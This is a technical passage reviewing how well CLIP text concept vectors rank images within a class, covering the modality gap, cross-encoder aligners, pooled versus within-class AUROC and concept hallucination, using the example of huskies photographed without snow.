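A researcher could try to remove the gap before comparing text vectors with images. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing so in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. Centring subtracts the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the texts. The shift method from *Mind the Gap* does the same, then adds the midpoint of the two averages to both sets. Both methods make the average image and text embeddings almost identical.

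Centring and the shift had very different effects on matching images with captions. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, the right match came first 88.2% of the time before any change, 89.8% after centring and 70.4% after the shift. The algebra above suggests that the shift did harm because it adds a vector to the text side, and images differ along that vector. Using a random vector in place of the midpoint also lowered the figure, to 74.5%. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) likewise says that, in classification, bringing the centres closer can change the order of the scores and lower accuracy.

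It is less clear that centring helps. *TowerBridge* (2026) reports that centring lowered retrieval performance on MS-COCO, measured as the sum of six recall percentages, by an average of 20.2 points across 24 models. Removing both the gap direction and the direction of the common mean lowered it by 48.6 points. Dhimoïla and colleagues used embeddings that they had first compressed and reconstructed, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither test ranked images of one class by a concept, so it is safest to rank the images with and without centring and look at those whose rank changes.

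### One concept, two directions

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that image and text embeddings differ by more than a constant, so centring them may not be enough. One concept can lie along different directions for images and for text, which the paper calls cross-modal feature heterogeneity. *TextME* (2026), a method for connecting encoders using text alone, assumes that the difference is constant and treats centred text and image embeddings as functionally equivalent.

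They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, where each direction ideally stands for one concept. They trained one autoencoder on the image embeddings of MS-COCO and another on the text embeddings, each with 8,192 directions. They then matched directions across the two by measuring how often both were active for the same image-caption pair.

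Images and text did not share the same directions. Better-matched pairs tended to have a smaller cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity, so zero for identical directions), but the distance stayed well above zero even for pairs whose activity had a correlation of 0.8 or more. This held for CLIP and three similar models, and for larger versions of all four. The distance between matched directions was 0.42 for baseball, an angle of about 55 degrees, and 0.50 for policemen, an angle of 60 degrees.

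To see what this could do to a ranking, suppose that an image embedding is a sum $\sum_i z_i\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the image direction of concept $i$ and $z_i$ is how strongly the image shows it. Let $\psi_s$ be the text direction for snow. The score is

$$\psi_s\cdot x=z_s\,(\psi_s\cdot\phi_s)+\sum_{i\neq s}z_i\,(\psi_s\cdot\phi_i)$$

The first term is the contribution from snow. A mismatch between $\psi_s$ and $\phi_s$ shrinks this term by the same factor for every image, which is harmless by itself. The second term is harmful if the text direction for snow overlaps with the image directions of other things.

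In an invented example, the text direction for snow has a dot product of 0.6 with the image direction for snow and 0.3 with the image direction for pine trees. A picture of a husky on open snow contains 0.3 of the snow image direction and none of the tree direction, so it scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A picture of a husky in a forest with a little snow contains 0.1 of the snow direction and 0.5 of the tree direction, so it scores 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21 and ranks higher. Subtracting a constant from every score can't correct this, because the error depends on how much forest each picture shows.

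Lee and colleagues didn't measure how often such errors occur in rankings. Their distances are also estimates, and some of the distance may come from the sparse autoencoders, because the directions an autoencoder finds often vary considerably between training runs, as Dhimoïla and colleagues note. Lee and colleagues also prove that any modality gap implies at least one mismatched direction, but the proof assumes the embeddings have no constant offset. An offset could produce a gap by itself, so the measured distances are better evidence of mismatched directions than the proof is.

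Dhimoïla and colleagues interpret the space differently. They trained a single autoencoder on both image and text embeddings, encouraging it to represent each concept with the same direction in both. In their account, the shared directions allow images to be matched with text, while directions specific to images or to text produce the gap. Removing the specific directions nearly closed the gap and barely affected matching in some larger models. In CLIP ViT-B/32, however, the share of correct first matches fell from 88.2% to 76.0%, so either the removed directions contained useful information or the shared ones were incomplete.

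Lee and colleagues object that a shared direction has to be a compromise between the image and text directions. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the best single direction lies halfway between them and misses a quarter of the squared length of each. Both accounts, however, imply that the difference between images and text varies from item to item, and Dhimoïla and colleagues point out that such a difference can change a ranking.

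The mismatch may be worse for unusual concepts. Lee and colleagues suggest that training aligns frequent concepts more strongly than rare ones, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the prompt "in snow" should work better than "in a salt marsh".

Their matching also offers a possible correction. To find an image direction for a concept, they first pick the text direction that is much more active for captions mentioning the concept than for other captions, then take the image direction matched to it. They used such directions to move image embeddings towards 80 kinds of object, which retrieved pictures of the object more reliably than using directions from shared autoencoders. Someone ranking huskies could likewise use the image direction for snow, but would need many captioned images to train the autoencoders.

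### Mapping another encoder's features into CLIP's space

A researcher may want to rank images using the features of a model other than CLIP, such as the model under study. Moayeri and colleagues do this with an aligner, a linear layer that predicts CLIP's embedding of an image from the other model's features. For the concept "in a tree", they used a ResNet (a convolutional network) trained with DINO, which needs no labels or text.

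If $f_s(x)$ is the other encoder's representation of image $x$ and $f_t(x)$ is CLIP's, the aligner solves

$$W,b=\arg\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|W^{\top}f_s(x)+b-f_t(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The training set $D$ is ImageNet's training images. Both encoders convert each image into a vector, and the aligner learns to map the first vector to the second. Moayeri and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16 as the target for their concept vectors. The training needs no labels or captions, and about six passes through the data are enough. The same aligner works for any number of phrases.

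The mapping is a linear layer so that it changes the content of the features as little as possible. A more flexible network could compute new features from them, and a good snow ranking might be due more to the mapping than to the encoder.

A random fifth of ImageNet's training images, about 256,000, was roughly enough for the mapping to reach full accuracy. Images from about a third of the classes were also roughly enough, which suggests that the mapping carries over to classes outside its training data. Moayeri and colleagues measured both figures with SimCLR, another image model, as the target, so the requirements for CLIP could differ.

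A least-squares fit with a constant $b$ gives the aligned features the same average as CLIP's image embeddings over the training images. This puts the aligned features on the image side of the modality gap, so $b$ doesn't close the gap. Everything said above about comparing CLIP's images with text also applies to the aligned features.

### How well the aligner fits

Moayeri and colleagues report two measures. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the aligner predicts on test images. Retained accuracy is the accuracy of the target model's classifier on the aligned features, divided by the target model's own accuracy. The table gives averages over several CLIP target models.

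| Encoders mapped into CLIP | $R^2$ | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets trained with labels | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Vision transformers trained with labels | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| ResNets trained without labels | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Vision transformers trained without labels | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| CLIP models | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In the last row, both models are versions of CLIP, and the aligner still leaves almost a quarter of the variation unexplained. By comparison, 0.73 is surprisingly high for a model trained without any text.

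Supervised vision transformers fit worst. Moayeri and colleagues suggest elsewhere that vision transformers are harder to align because some have fewer features than CLIP has dimensions. The smallest in this group have 192 features, while CLIP ViT-B/16 has 512 dimensions. After a linear mapping, their image vectors can vary in at most 192 independent directions, and a concept vector perpendicular to all of them would have the same dot product with every image.

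Neither measure shows whether the aligner preserves information about snow. Retained accuracy depends on telling classes apart, whereas ranking huskies depends on differences within one class. An $R^2$ of 0.70 could also occur despite a poor fit within classes. For example, if differences between classes make up 60% of the variation, and the aligner predicts 90% of that part but only 40% of the variation within classes, the total $R^2$ is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. It would be better to compute $R^2$ for CLIP's snow score alone, among images of a single class. This needs no labels because both sets of scores are already available.

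### Training the aligner on class labels

Moayeri and colleagues also tried another objective for training the aligner, which still maps features into CLIP's space. This objective compares the aligned features with CLIP's text embeddings of the class names instead of CLIP's image embedding. It rewards high similarity with the correct name, so it requires labelled images.

They tested both versions on two ResNets and two vision transformers. The figures below give the label-trained aligner's zero-shot accuracy minus the original aligner's, in percentage points.

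| Tasks | All four encoders | ResNets | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to ImageNet | +5.0 | +1.5 | +8.5 |
| Not related to ImageNet | −11.2 | −14.7 | −7.7 |

The related tasks use ImageNet's own classes or broader groups of them, while the unrelated ones include textures, colours, shapes and hair colour. According to Moayeri and colleagues, the loss occurs because the label-trained aligner can discard any information that doesn't help tell the class names apart. The original objective trains the aligner to predict the whole embedding, including the parts unrelated to the class.

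This matters for finding counterexamples, because a spurious cue is by definition not part of the class. An aligner trained on class labels is not trained to keep snow as a separate direction. It may even move a snowy picture towards the word "husky" instead of "in snow", because huskies and snow usually occur together in the training images.

The original aligner may have a milder form of the same problem. If the other encoder's features contain little information about snow, the aligner can best predict CLIP's snow component from whatever accompanies snow in ImageNet, such as the look of a sled dog. The huskies that look most like typical sled dogs would then get the highest snow scores, and the bottom of the ranking would contain blurred or oddly posed huskies, some of them standing in snow. Nobody has measured this effect for "in snow", but training the aligner on images where snow appears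 with a wider variety of things should reduce it.

### Mapping text into the other model's space

The mapping can also run the other way, from CLIP into the other model's feature space. A researcher would map the text vector once and compare it with the other model's original features. Moayeri and colleagues found this less effective, possibly because CLIP's space usually has fewer dimensions than the other model's.

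The modality gap may be another reason. An aligner trained only on image embeddings is applied to text embeddings, which lie outside the region it was fitted on. Image embeddings barely vary along the gap, so they provide little information about how to map that direction. Any error there adds roughly the same vector to every mapped text concept, which can change a ranking.

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, include text in the training. They learn two linear layers, $h$ from CLIP to the target model and $g$ back again. Write $I_C$ and $T_C$ for CLIP's image and text embeddings and $I_M$ for the target model's image features. The first part of the loss compares the two models on the same images:

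$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mse}}=\|h(I_C)-I_M\|^2+\|g(I_M)-I_C\|^2$$

The second part, the cycle loss, requires a vector to return to its starting point after a trip through both layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=\|h(g(I_M))-I_M\|+\|g(h(I_C))-I_C\|+\|g(h(T_C))-T_C\|$$

The last term involves text, which the target model can't process, so there is no correct output to compare $h(T_C)$ with. The cycle loss can still penalise $h$ for losing information about the text, but it doesn't guarantee that $h$ maps a phrase close to the features of matching images, since $g$ could also recover the phrase from a vector far from those features.

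For a phrase $c$, the concept vector is $h$ applied to CLIP's embedding of $c$. For a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues trained both layers on 20% of ImageNet's training images. They then calculated how sensitive each class score is to a concept, as in the original work on concept activation vectors. At the last layer before the class scores, this calculation needs no images because the sensitivity is the dot product of the concept vector with the class's weights. Some unrelated phrases scored highly, and Nicolson and colleagues name an imperfect mapping as one possible cause.

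Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, avoid mapping text altogether. They run a pool of images through CLIP and record each image's score for a phrase. Then they train a vector in the target model's space to reproduce those scores:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\big(\cos(v_c,f(x))-\tilde a_c(x)\big)^2$$

Here $R$ is the pool of images, $f(x)$ is the target model's representation, $v_c$ is the vector to be learned and $\tilde a_c(x)$ is CLIP's score after rescaling. The rescaling is necessary because CLIP's similarities between images and text have a different average and spread from the similarities inside the target model. Huang and colleagues standardize CLIP's scores, then scale and shift them to match the average and standard deviation of similarities between images in the target model, which leaves their order unchanged. They also average the text embeddings over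 several prompts, and give more weight to images that represent the concept consistently. That weighting uses example images known to show the concept, so the full method isn't built from text alone.

LG-CAV resembles Moayeri and colleagues' aligner more than it first appears to. The dot product of a concept vector $v$ with aligned features is

$$v\cdot\big(W^{\top}f_s(x)+b\big)=(Wv)\cdot f_s(x)+v\cdot b$$

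The last term is the same for every image, so ranking aligned features by their dot product with $v$ gives the same order as ranking the original features by their dot product with $Wv$, a concept vector in the other encoder's space. At the minimum of the aligner's loss, the aligned features' dot product with $v$ is also the best linear prediction of CLIP's score for the phrase. LG-CAV trains a vector for one phrase at a time to match CLIP's scores, whereas the aligner produces such vectors for every phrase at once.

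### Which model a ranking reflects

A ranking based on aligned features therefore estimates CLIP's ranking, but only as far as the other encoder's features can predict it. The text vector for "in snow" comes from CLIP, the image features come from the other encoder, and the aligner connects the two. A low score can mean that the picture has no snow, that the other encoder didn't represent the snow, or that the aligner didn't preserve that information.

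Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) object to using CLIP to explain another classifier in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*. They argue that this interprets the classifier through CLIP's notion of similarity and may import CLIP's biases, such as its sensitivity to writing in a picture. The linear aligner can reproduce such biases only as far as the other encoder's features predict them. This restriction can also filter out some of CLIP's errors, which might be why most aligned models recognised colours better than CLIP.

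Sammani and colleagues also object that Moayeri and colleagues' method doesn't use the classifier's output. Their own method, TextUnlock, maps a classifier's features into the space of an ordinary text encoder. They train the mapping so that an image's similarities to the class names reproduce the classifier's probabilities. This training doesn't use CLIP or labels. The converted classifiers lose about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on average.

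For finding counterexamples, this has a drawback similar to that of the label-trained aligner. The training uses only class names, so any link between an image and "snow" must come from how the text encoder relates snow to those names. A husky on bare ground could score high for snow because the classifier recognises a husky and the text encoder places "husky" near "snow". Such a score would be informative about the classifier's associations, but it would make the search miss the image it is supposed to find.

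The choice of features should therefore depend on the purpose. CLIP's own image embeddings are the most direct way to find huskies without snow, since they avoid the aligner's errors. However, Moayeri and colleagues argue that a model trained on the dataset may represent its images better, which would favour aligned features for specialised collections. Studying what a particular encoder represents requires aligned features, with CLIP's own ranking as a check. If a husky photograph clearly shows snow but ranks low for snow with aligned features and high with CLIP's, either the encoder did not represent the snow or the aligner did not preserve it.

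## How accurately text vectors rank images by concept

Finding huskies without snow depends on how well the concept score ranks images within one class. Most published tests pool images from many classes, which makes the task easier. In one pooled test, vectors built from text reached an average AUROC of 0.8. When researchers compared images of the same class with and without a small detail, such as a tail, the AUROC was about 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. Neither test included snow, so any estimate for snow must be inferred from results for other concepts.

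### The 2023 measurements

Moayeri and colleagues checked their scores on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes with labels for 28 attributes. They built each attribute's vector from the templates alone, without averaging over class names, and compared it with ResNet-50 features that an aligner had mapped into CLIP's space. The scores predicted the attributes with an average AUROC of 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. AUROC was highest for parts, where it was nearly perfect, and lowest for colours.

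They also trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the 28 scores. The result is a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image for a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. It classified 93.8% of the images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a classifier given the true attribute labels.

That result is weaker evidence for the scores than it seems, because scores can identify a class without measuring the concepts they are named after. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared how well several bottleneck models detected a red pill in synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. A model trained on CLIP's scores had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on expert labels, but the CLIP-based model's concepts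 were far less accurate.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested their vectors with zero-shot classification. On a task with 17 broad categories, such as salamander, turtle and lizard, self-supervised vision transformers trained on ImageNet images without labels reached 85% accuracy when mapped into CLIP's space. Guessing would give about 6%. On digits, most models barely beat guessing, and CLIP itself struggled with handwritten ones. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models don't distinguish digits because doing so hardly helps with ImageNet. A text vector for "seven" can't rank images of sevens above images of fours if the image features don't separate the two digits.

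### Why pooling classes raises the AUROC

Suppose a test set contains 100 planes and 100 dogs, and 90 of the planes and 10 of the dogs have the attribute. A score that is 1 for every plane and 0 for every dog is useless for detecting the attribute, because it depends only on the class. The images form 10,000 pairs of one image with the attribute and one without it, and a pair with tied scores counts as half correct.

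| Image with the attribute | Image without it | Pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | Dog | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | Right |
| Plane | Plane | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tied |
| Dog | Dog | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tied |
| Dog | Plane | 10 × 10 = 100 | Wrong |

The pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. Within each class, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. A score that placed every plane above every dog but ordered the images within each class exactly backwards would still reach a pooled AUROC of 0.81.

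Adding classes makes the problem worse. With ten classes of equal size, at most a tenth of the pairs come from the same class, however the attribute is spread among them. Replacing a random order with a perfect one within every class would therefore raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.05, so an average of 0.8 on ten classes gives almost no information about the order within any one of them.

This may also explain why parts did so well on RIVAL10 and colours so badly. Nearly all planes and birds have wings and no truck does, so a score that only tracks the class will predict wings very well. It will do much worse on "red", since cars and trucks come in many colours. A classifier given only the attribute labels identified the class 94.5% of the time, so the attributes in RIVAL10 do differ sharply between classes. The gap may reflect how closely each attribute follows the class more than how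 well CLIP detects it.

Pooled AUROC is the right measure for searching a mixed collection for any picture with wings. A researcher looking for counterexamples should instead compute the AUROC separately for each class and average the results.

### Concept hallucination within a class

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison within classes. The paper studies concept hallucination, in which CLIP gives a high score to a concept that the picture suggests but doesn't show.

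They chose combinations of two classes and a concept, where the concept is strongly linked to the first class and never occurs in the second. One combination was tiger cat, gondola and "tail". They then compared CLIP's scores for the concept in three groups of images:

- images of the first class that show the concept, such as cats with a visible tail
- images of the first class that don't show it, such as cats whose tail is out of view
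- images of the second class, such as gondolas.

Ten of the combinations came from ImageNet, with concepts such as the paw of a lesser panda, the wheel of a Model T and the dial of an analogue clock. Nine came from MonumAI, a collection of photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as the pointed arch in Gothic buildings. The last ten came from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with concepts such as "long tail", "white belly" and "black wingtips". For each combination, Kazmierczak and colleagues drew images at random and repeated the comparison ten times.

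The scores are cosine similarities on a scale of 100. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the concept had a higher average score than the group with it. A failure rate of 0.40 means that 40% of the group comparisons came out wrong, not that CLIP scored 40% of the images wrongly. If the concept had no effect on the score, the failure rate would be about 0.50. The table also gives the AUROC for telling apart the first two groups, which belong to the same class.

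| Dataset | First class, concept visible | First class, concept not visible | Second class | Failure rate | AUROC within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 | 0.495 |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 | 0.550 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 | 0.485 |

On ImageNet, the average score fell by 0.17 when the part was out of view and by another 4.36 when the class changed, so the score for "tail" depends more on whether the picture shows a cat or a gondola than on whether a tail is visible. This is close to the invented example with planes and dogs, and a pooled test on the same images would have made the scores look good.

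*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) describes the same effect with a larger version of CLIP. In pictures of cats, dogs and cars, the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rose and fell together, and the score for "tail" was high even for pictures of only a cat's face.

### How far the study can be trusted

Several features of the 2025 study's design put CLIP at a disadvantage. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the images without the visible part include many more close-ups, which tend to get higher scores. A close-up of a cat's face leaves out the tail but fills the frame with cat, which may raise its score for anything related to cats. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the missing tail with an opposing effect of framing.

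The labels for CUB are another weakness, because they came from Grounding DINO, a model that locates things named in a text, and not from people. Debole and colleagues compared Grounding DINO's labels on CUB with expert ones and measured a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. The parts it misses accumulate in the group labelled as lacking them. CUB has about 60 photographs per species. If 54 of them show the part and the detector misses five, the group labelled as lacking the part has 11 photographs, five of which show it. Even a score that perfectly separated photographs with the part from those without it would then have an AUROC of only about 0.77 against these labels.

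Some of the concepts also have technical names, such as "serliana" for a kind of three-part window and "lamellae" for the gills of a mushroom. These words may be too rare in CLIP's training data for the model to associate them with images of the things they name.

None of this fully explains an AUROC of 0.5. The ImageNet labels came from PartImageNet++, a separate dataset of outlined parts, and the result there was just as poor, even though "tail", "wheel" and "paw" are common words. But 29 combinations are too few to show which kinds of part are hardest.

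Kazmierczak and colleagues then tried to recover the missing information. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches, and components called attention heads combine information from them. The concept score is approximately the sum of the contributions from every head and patch. Their method, CHILI, weights heads more heavily when their contributions overlap with the outline of the concept in annotated images. It raised the AUROC within the class to 0.596 on ImageNet, 0.587 on MonumAI and 0.533 on CUB. So the embeddings contain some information about visible parts that the ordinary score doesn't use, but even the improved scores are too weak to find counterexamples. CHILI also needs outlines of the concept, which removes the main advantage of starting from text.

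### Whether snow behaves like a tail

Text vectors are likely to rank images more accurately for snow than for visible tails. The embedding summarises the whole picture, and snow often covers half of it, while a tail may take up a few patches. People also tend to mention a striking setting in a caption, but they rarely write that a cat's tail is out of view. The captions CLIP learned from therefore gave it much more information for separating snowy pictures from others than for separating visible tails from hidden ones.

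"Absent" also means different things in the two cases. A person asked whether "tail" fits a picture of a cat might hesitate if the tail is out of view, because the cat still has one. There is no such ambiguity about whether "snow" fits a picture of a husky on a lawn.

On the other hand, the study chose concepts strongly linked to the class, as spurious cues also are. If a husky raises CLIP's score for a tail even when no tail is visible, it may also raise the score for snow when there is none. This matters for ranking huskies by snow only if the effect varies from husky to husky, for example if dogs in a harness get a higher score for snow than dogs without one. The bigger problem in the study was that the visible part added almost nothing to the score, which seems less likely for something as large as a snowfield.

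*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) provides the most relevant test of whether CLIP can identify a setting. The researchers used CLIP to find the minority group within a class, such as waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. They assigned each image to the closest prompt of the form "a photo of a bird in the [group]", with words such as "forest" in the slot. They describe the resulting AUROC curves as near-optimal, well ahead of three earlier methods that didn't use such prompts. The method did equally well at finding men among people with blond hair, which shows that CLIP can also pick out cues other than backgrounds within a class.

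However, Waterbirds is easier than ordinary photographs because its birds are pasted onto backgrounds, so their pose and framing don't depend on the setting as they do for real huskies. Choosing the closest of several prompts also compares settings with one another, while ranking by "in snow" uses a single vector. The result supports using text vectors for settings, but an AUROC near 1 is unlikely on real photographs of huskies.

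Moayeri and colleagues provide weaker evidence about concepts that describe an image's setting. They compared scores for "indoors" between ImageNet and ObjectNet, a dataset of objects photographed in people's homes. ObjectNet's scores were higher, and the difference was statistically significant. But the two datasets contain different mixes of objects, which could explain the difference, and a pooled AUROC has the same problem.

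### Concepts that come in degrees

Pictures of huskies can show anything from a dusting of snow to a deep drift, so a good ranking should also put intermediate pictures in the middle. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2025) studied such rankings with seven encoders and nine datasets. The attributes were age, crowd size, three head angles, aesthetic quality and the decade a picture was taken. Most of these datasets contain a single kind of picture, such as faces or crowds, so ranking them is much closer to ranking huskies by snow than a test that sorts planes from dogs would be.

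To find out what the image embeddings contain, Sonthalia and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the embeddings to the labels, then ranked new images along the direction given by the regression weights. On Adience, a dataset of faces in eight age groups, the Spearman correlation with the true order averaged 0.861 over the seven encoders. The same procedure gave 0.266 with untrained encoders. A small neural network in place of the linear regression reached only 0.878, so nearly all the age information the network could extract lay along a single direction.

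They then replaced the learned direction with a vector built from text. One version used the embedding of a single prompt, and the other used the difference between the embeddings of two prompts that describe opposite extremes, such as a young and an old person. A language model wrote 500 single prompts and 100 pairs. The table shows the best results from these prompts, and the figures are averages over three versions of CLIP.

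| Attribute and dataset | Direction from labels | Difference of two prompts | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.917 | 0.782 | 0.670 |
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.817 | 0.600 | 0.577 |
| Head pitch (Kinect) | 0.887 | 0.617 | 0.520 |
| Head yaw (Kinect) | 0.307 | 0.060 | 0.117 |
| Head roll (Kinect) | 0.057 | −0.010 | −0.070 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-B) | 0.880 | 0.535 | 0.590 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.867 | 0.315 | 0.523 |
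| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-A) | 0.763 | 0.242 | 0.487 |
| Picture quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.103 |
| Picture quality (AVA) | 0.720 | 0.410 | 0.367 |
| Decade (Historical Color Images) | 0.790 | 0.449 | 0.190 |

For every attribute, text vectors ranked images less accurately than vectors built from labels. The images were the same, so the difference comes from the text vectors. For crowds, ages and decades, CLIP's image embeddings contain a direction that ranks images well, but no prompt in the search came close to it. For head roll (tilting the head towards a shoulder), even labels hardly helped, so better wording wouldn't help either. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that images can be ranked well by an attribute when the training data varied a lot in that attribute.

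A researcher who has no labels and writes one reasonable phrase for snow should also expect lower figures than these, because choosing the best of 500 prompts requires knowing the right order. Taking differences raised the correlation for aesthetic quality on KonIQ-10k from 0.103 to 0.547, but lowered the correlation on all three crowd datasets. This may be because "an empty street" and "a huge crowd" differ in more ways than the number of people, and the crowd datasets contain few empty streets.

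Text compares more favourably with small sets of images. On Adience, the difference between the embeddings of two photographs from opposite ends of the age range gave an average correlation of about 0.75, and the best pair of prompts did about as well.

Labels also lose much of their advantage when they come from another dataset. A direction that Sonthalia and colleagues learned from UTKFace had a correlation of 0.55 on Adience, lower than either text method. For aesthetic quality, a direction learned from AVA reached 0.45 on KonIQ-10k, while the best pair of prompts reached 0.547. For crowds, however, a direction learned from UCF-QNRF reached 0.82 on ShanghaiTech-A, far above the 0.487 from text. The comparison is rough because the prompt search used the target dataset's labels, but it suggests that a learned direction can depend on its training images as much as a text vector depends on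 its wording.

### Colours

Colour affects CLIP's image embeddings strongly enough to override an object's shape, despite the low scores for colours on RIVAL10. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 81.02% on standard pictures and 51.25% on pictures of the same kinds of things in unusual colours. When shown a yellow eggplant, CLIP's predictions shifted towards other yellow things, such as lemons.

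An image's score for "yellow" can rise for reasons other than the object's colour. The text vector may include things associated with the word, such as lemons, and the image embedding doesn't clearly separate an object's colour from the colours around it. One of Moayeri and colleagues' bottleneck models misclassified a truck as a ship, and the concept "blue" accounted for the largest change between its scores for the two classes. They suspect the blue sky behind the truck was responsible. Ranking trucks by "blue" could likewise place a white truck under a clear sky higher than a blue truck in a garage.

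Plain patches of colour avoid this difficulty because they have no background. Moayeri and colleagues tested 11 of them, one per colour, and most aligned models did better than CLIP. With so few images, one more correct answer raises accuracy by nine percentage points, so the comparison is not very informative. In the pictures of coloured shapes that Debole and colleagues used, CLIP's labels had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30 against the true labels. They suspect that CLIP struggled because the pictures were synthetic, since it must have seen ordinary colours and shapes in training. It could also have struggled because some pictures contained several coloured surfaces.

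### Newer encoders

SigLIP, a model from Google, resembles CLIP but learns from each image–text pair separately instead of comparing all the pairs in a batch. In *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), SigLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 77.1 over eight retrieval measures, against 70.0 for CLIP ViT-B/16. It also scored higher on all four measures of finding an image from a text, which is the direction that matters for ranking. However, retrieval mostly requires distinguishing different scenes, so a model that is better at it may not rank images any better within a class, for the same reason that a pooled AUROC can hide failure.

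*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared the concept scores of four vision-language models, including CLIP and SigLIP, on 100 ImageNet classes. The scores differed considerably in scale and spread, and in one of the other two models even random strings of characters scored highly. A cut-off chosen for one model, such as "snow is present above 0.25", is therefore unlikely to suit another. Rankings don't need a cut-off, so differences in scale alone don't affect them. No one appears to have measured how accurately SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, ranks images within a class by concept.

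### What to expect from each type of concept

The evidence on how accurately text vectors rank images within a class is uneven. For each type, the table lists the most relevant test and a judgment of how far to trust that ranking.

| Type of concept | Most relevant test | Expected ranking within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene, such as "in snow" | Waterbirds on land | Probably good, though nobody pasted real huskies onto their backgrounds |
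| Separate object, such as a harness | Zero-shot classification of broad categories | Good if the object is large, uncertain if it is small or usual for the class |
| Part, such as a tail | Parts within classes on ImageNet and CUB | Close to guessing |
| Colour | RIVAL10 and objects in unusual colours | Unreliable if the background has strong colours |
| Degree, such as age | Faces, crowds and picture quality | Moderate, and clearly worse than with labels |

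The accuracy of text vectors is least certain for separate objects. The classification results concern the main subject of a picture, while a spurious object is usually something beside it, such as the fingers in a picture of a band aid. Fingers holding a band aid fill much of the frame, so text vectors may rank images by them about as accurately as by setting. For a small harness on a dog, the accuracy could be closer to that for a tail.

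A researcher can also measure the accuracy for a particular class and concept directly, by labelling a random sample of images. In the class of 1,300 sled dogs, of which 100 are not in snow, labelling 100 random photographs takes a few minutes and should turn up about eight without snow. If the true AUROC is 0.8, an estimate from this sample has a standard error of about 0.06, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful ranking from guessing. The sample should be random because labelling only the two ends of the ranking would leave out the difficult cases in the middle and inflate the score.

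## What the lowest-scoring images of a class show

Moayeri and colleagues showed images from both ends of a class's ranking by the "in snow" score, but did not measure how accurately the score ranks images within a class. Based on the lowest-scoring images, they suggested using text vectors to find counterexamples. How strong such evidence is depends on how rare counterexamples are in the class and how far up from the bottom of the ranking one looks.

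### The demonstration

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the vector for "in snow" and every ImageNet image.
2. Average the scores within each of the 1,000 classes and keep the classes with the highest averages.
3. Sort the images of each remaining class by score.
4. Look at the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images of each class.

Moayeri and colleagues published three figures of this kind. The main one is for "in a tree" and uses image features from the DINO-trained ResNet, mapped into CLIP's space. The classes with the highest average scores were things that often appear in trees. Within these classes, the highest-scoring images showed the tree prominently and the lowest-scoring ones had no tree.

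Another figure covers "red food" and the texture "polka-dotted". American lobster was among the top classes for "red food", and its lowest-scoring images showed uncooked lobsters. These are counterexamples of a sort, since live lobsters are usually dark and turn red when cooked. But "red food" combines two concepts, and an uncooked lobster on the seabed is neither red nor on a plate. If a classifier failed on such an image, the cause could be the colour or the missing plate. Separate vectors for "red" and "on a plate" would be more useful for finding out which.

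According to the caption of the appendix figure for "in snow", the least similar images "break a common spurious correlation for their classes". Moayeri and colleagues add that the method may therefore help find natural images that challenge models.

The researchers call this qualitative validation, which is fair. The figures show the highest- and lowest-scoring images of the top classes, and this fixed rule makes them better evidence than hand-picked examples would be. But the researchers chose which concepts to print, and the figures include only a few images from a few classes. They didn't count how many of the lowest-scoring images lack snow. They also didn't run a classifier on those images, so calling them "challenging" is a prediction.

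### Why the classes come first

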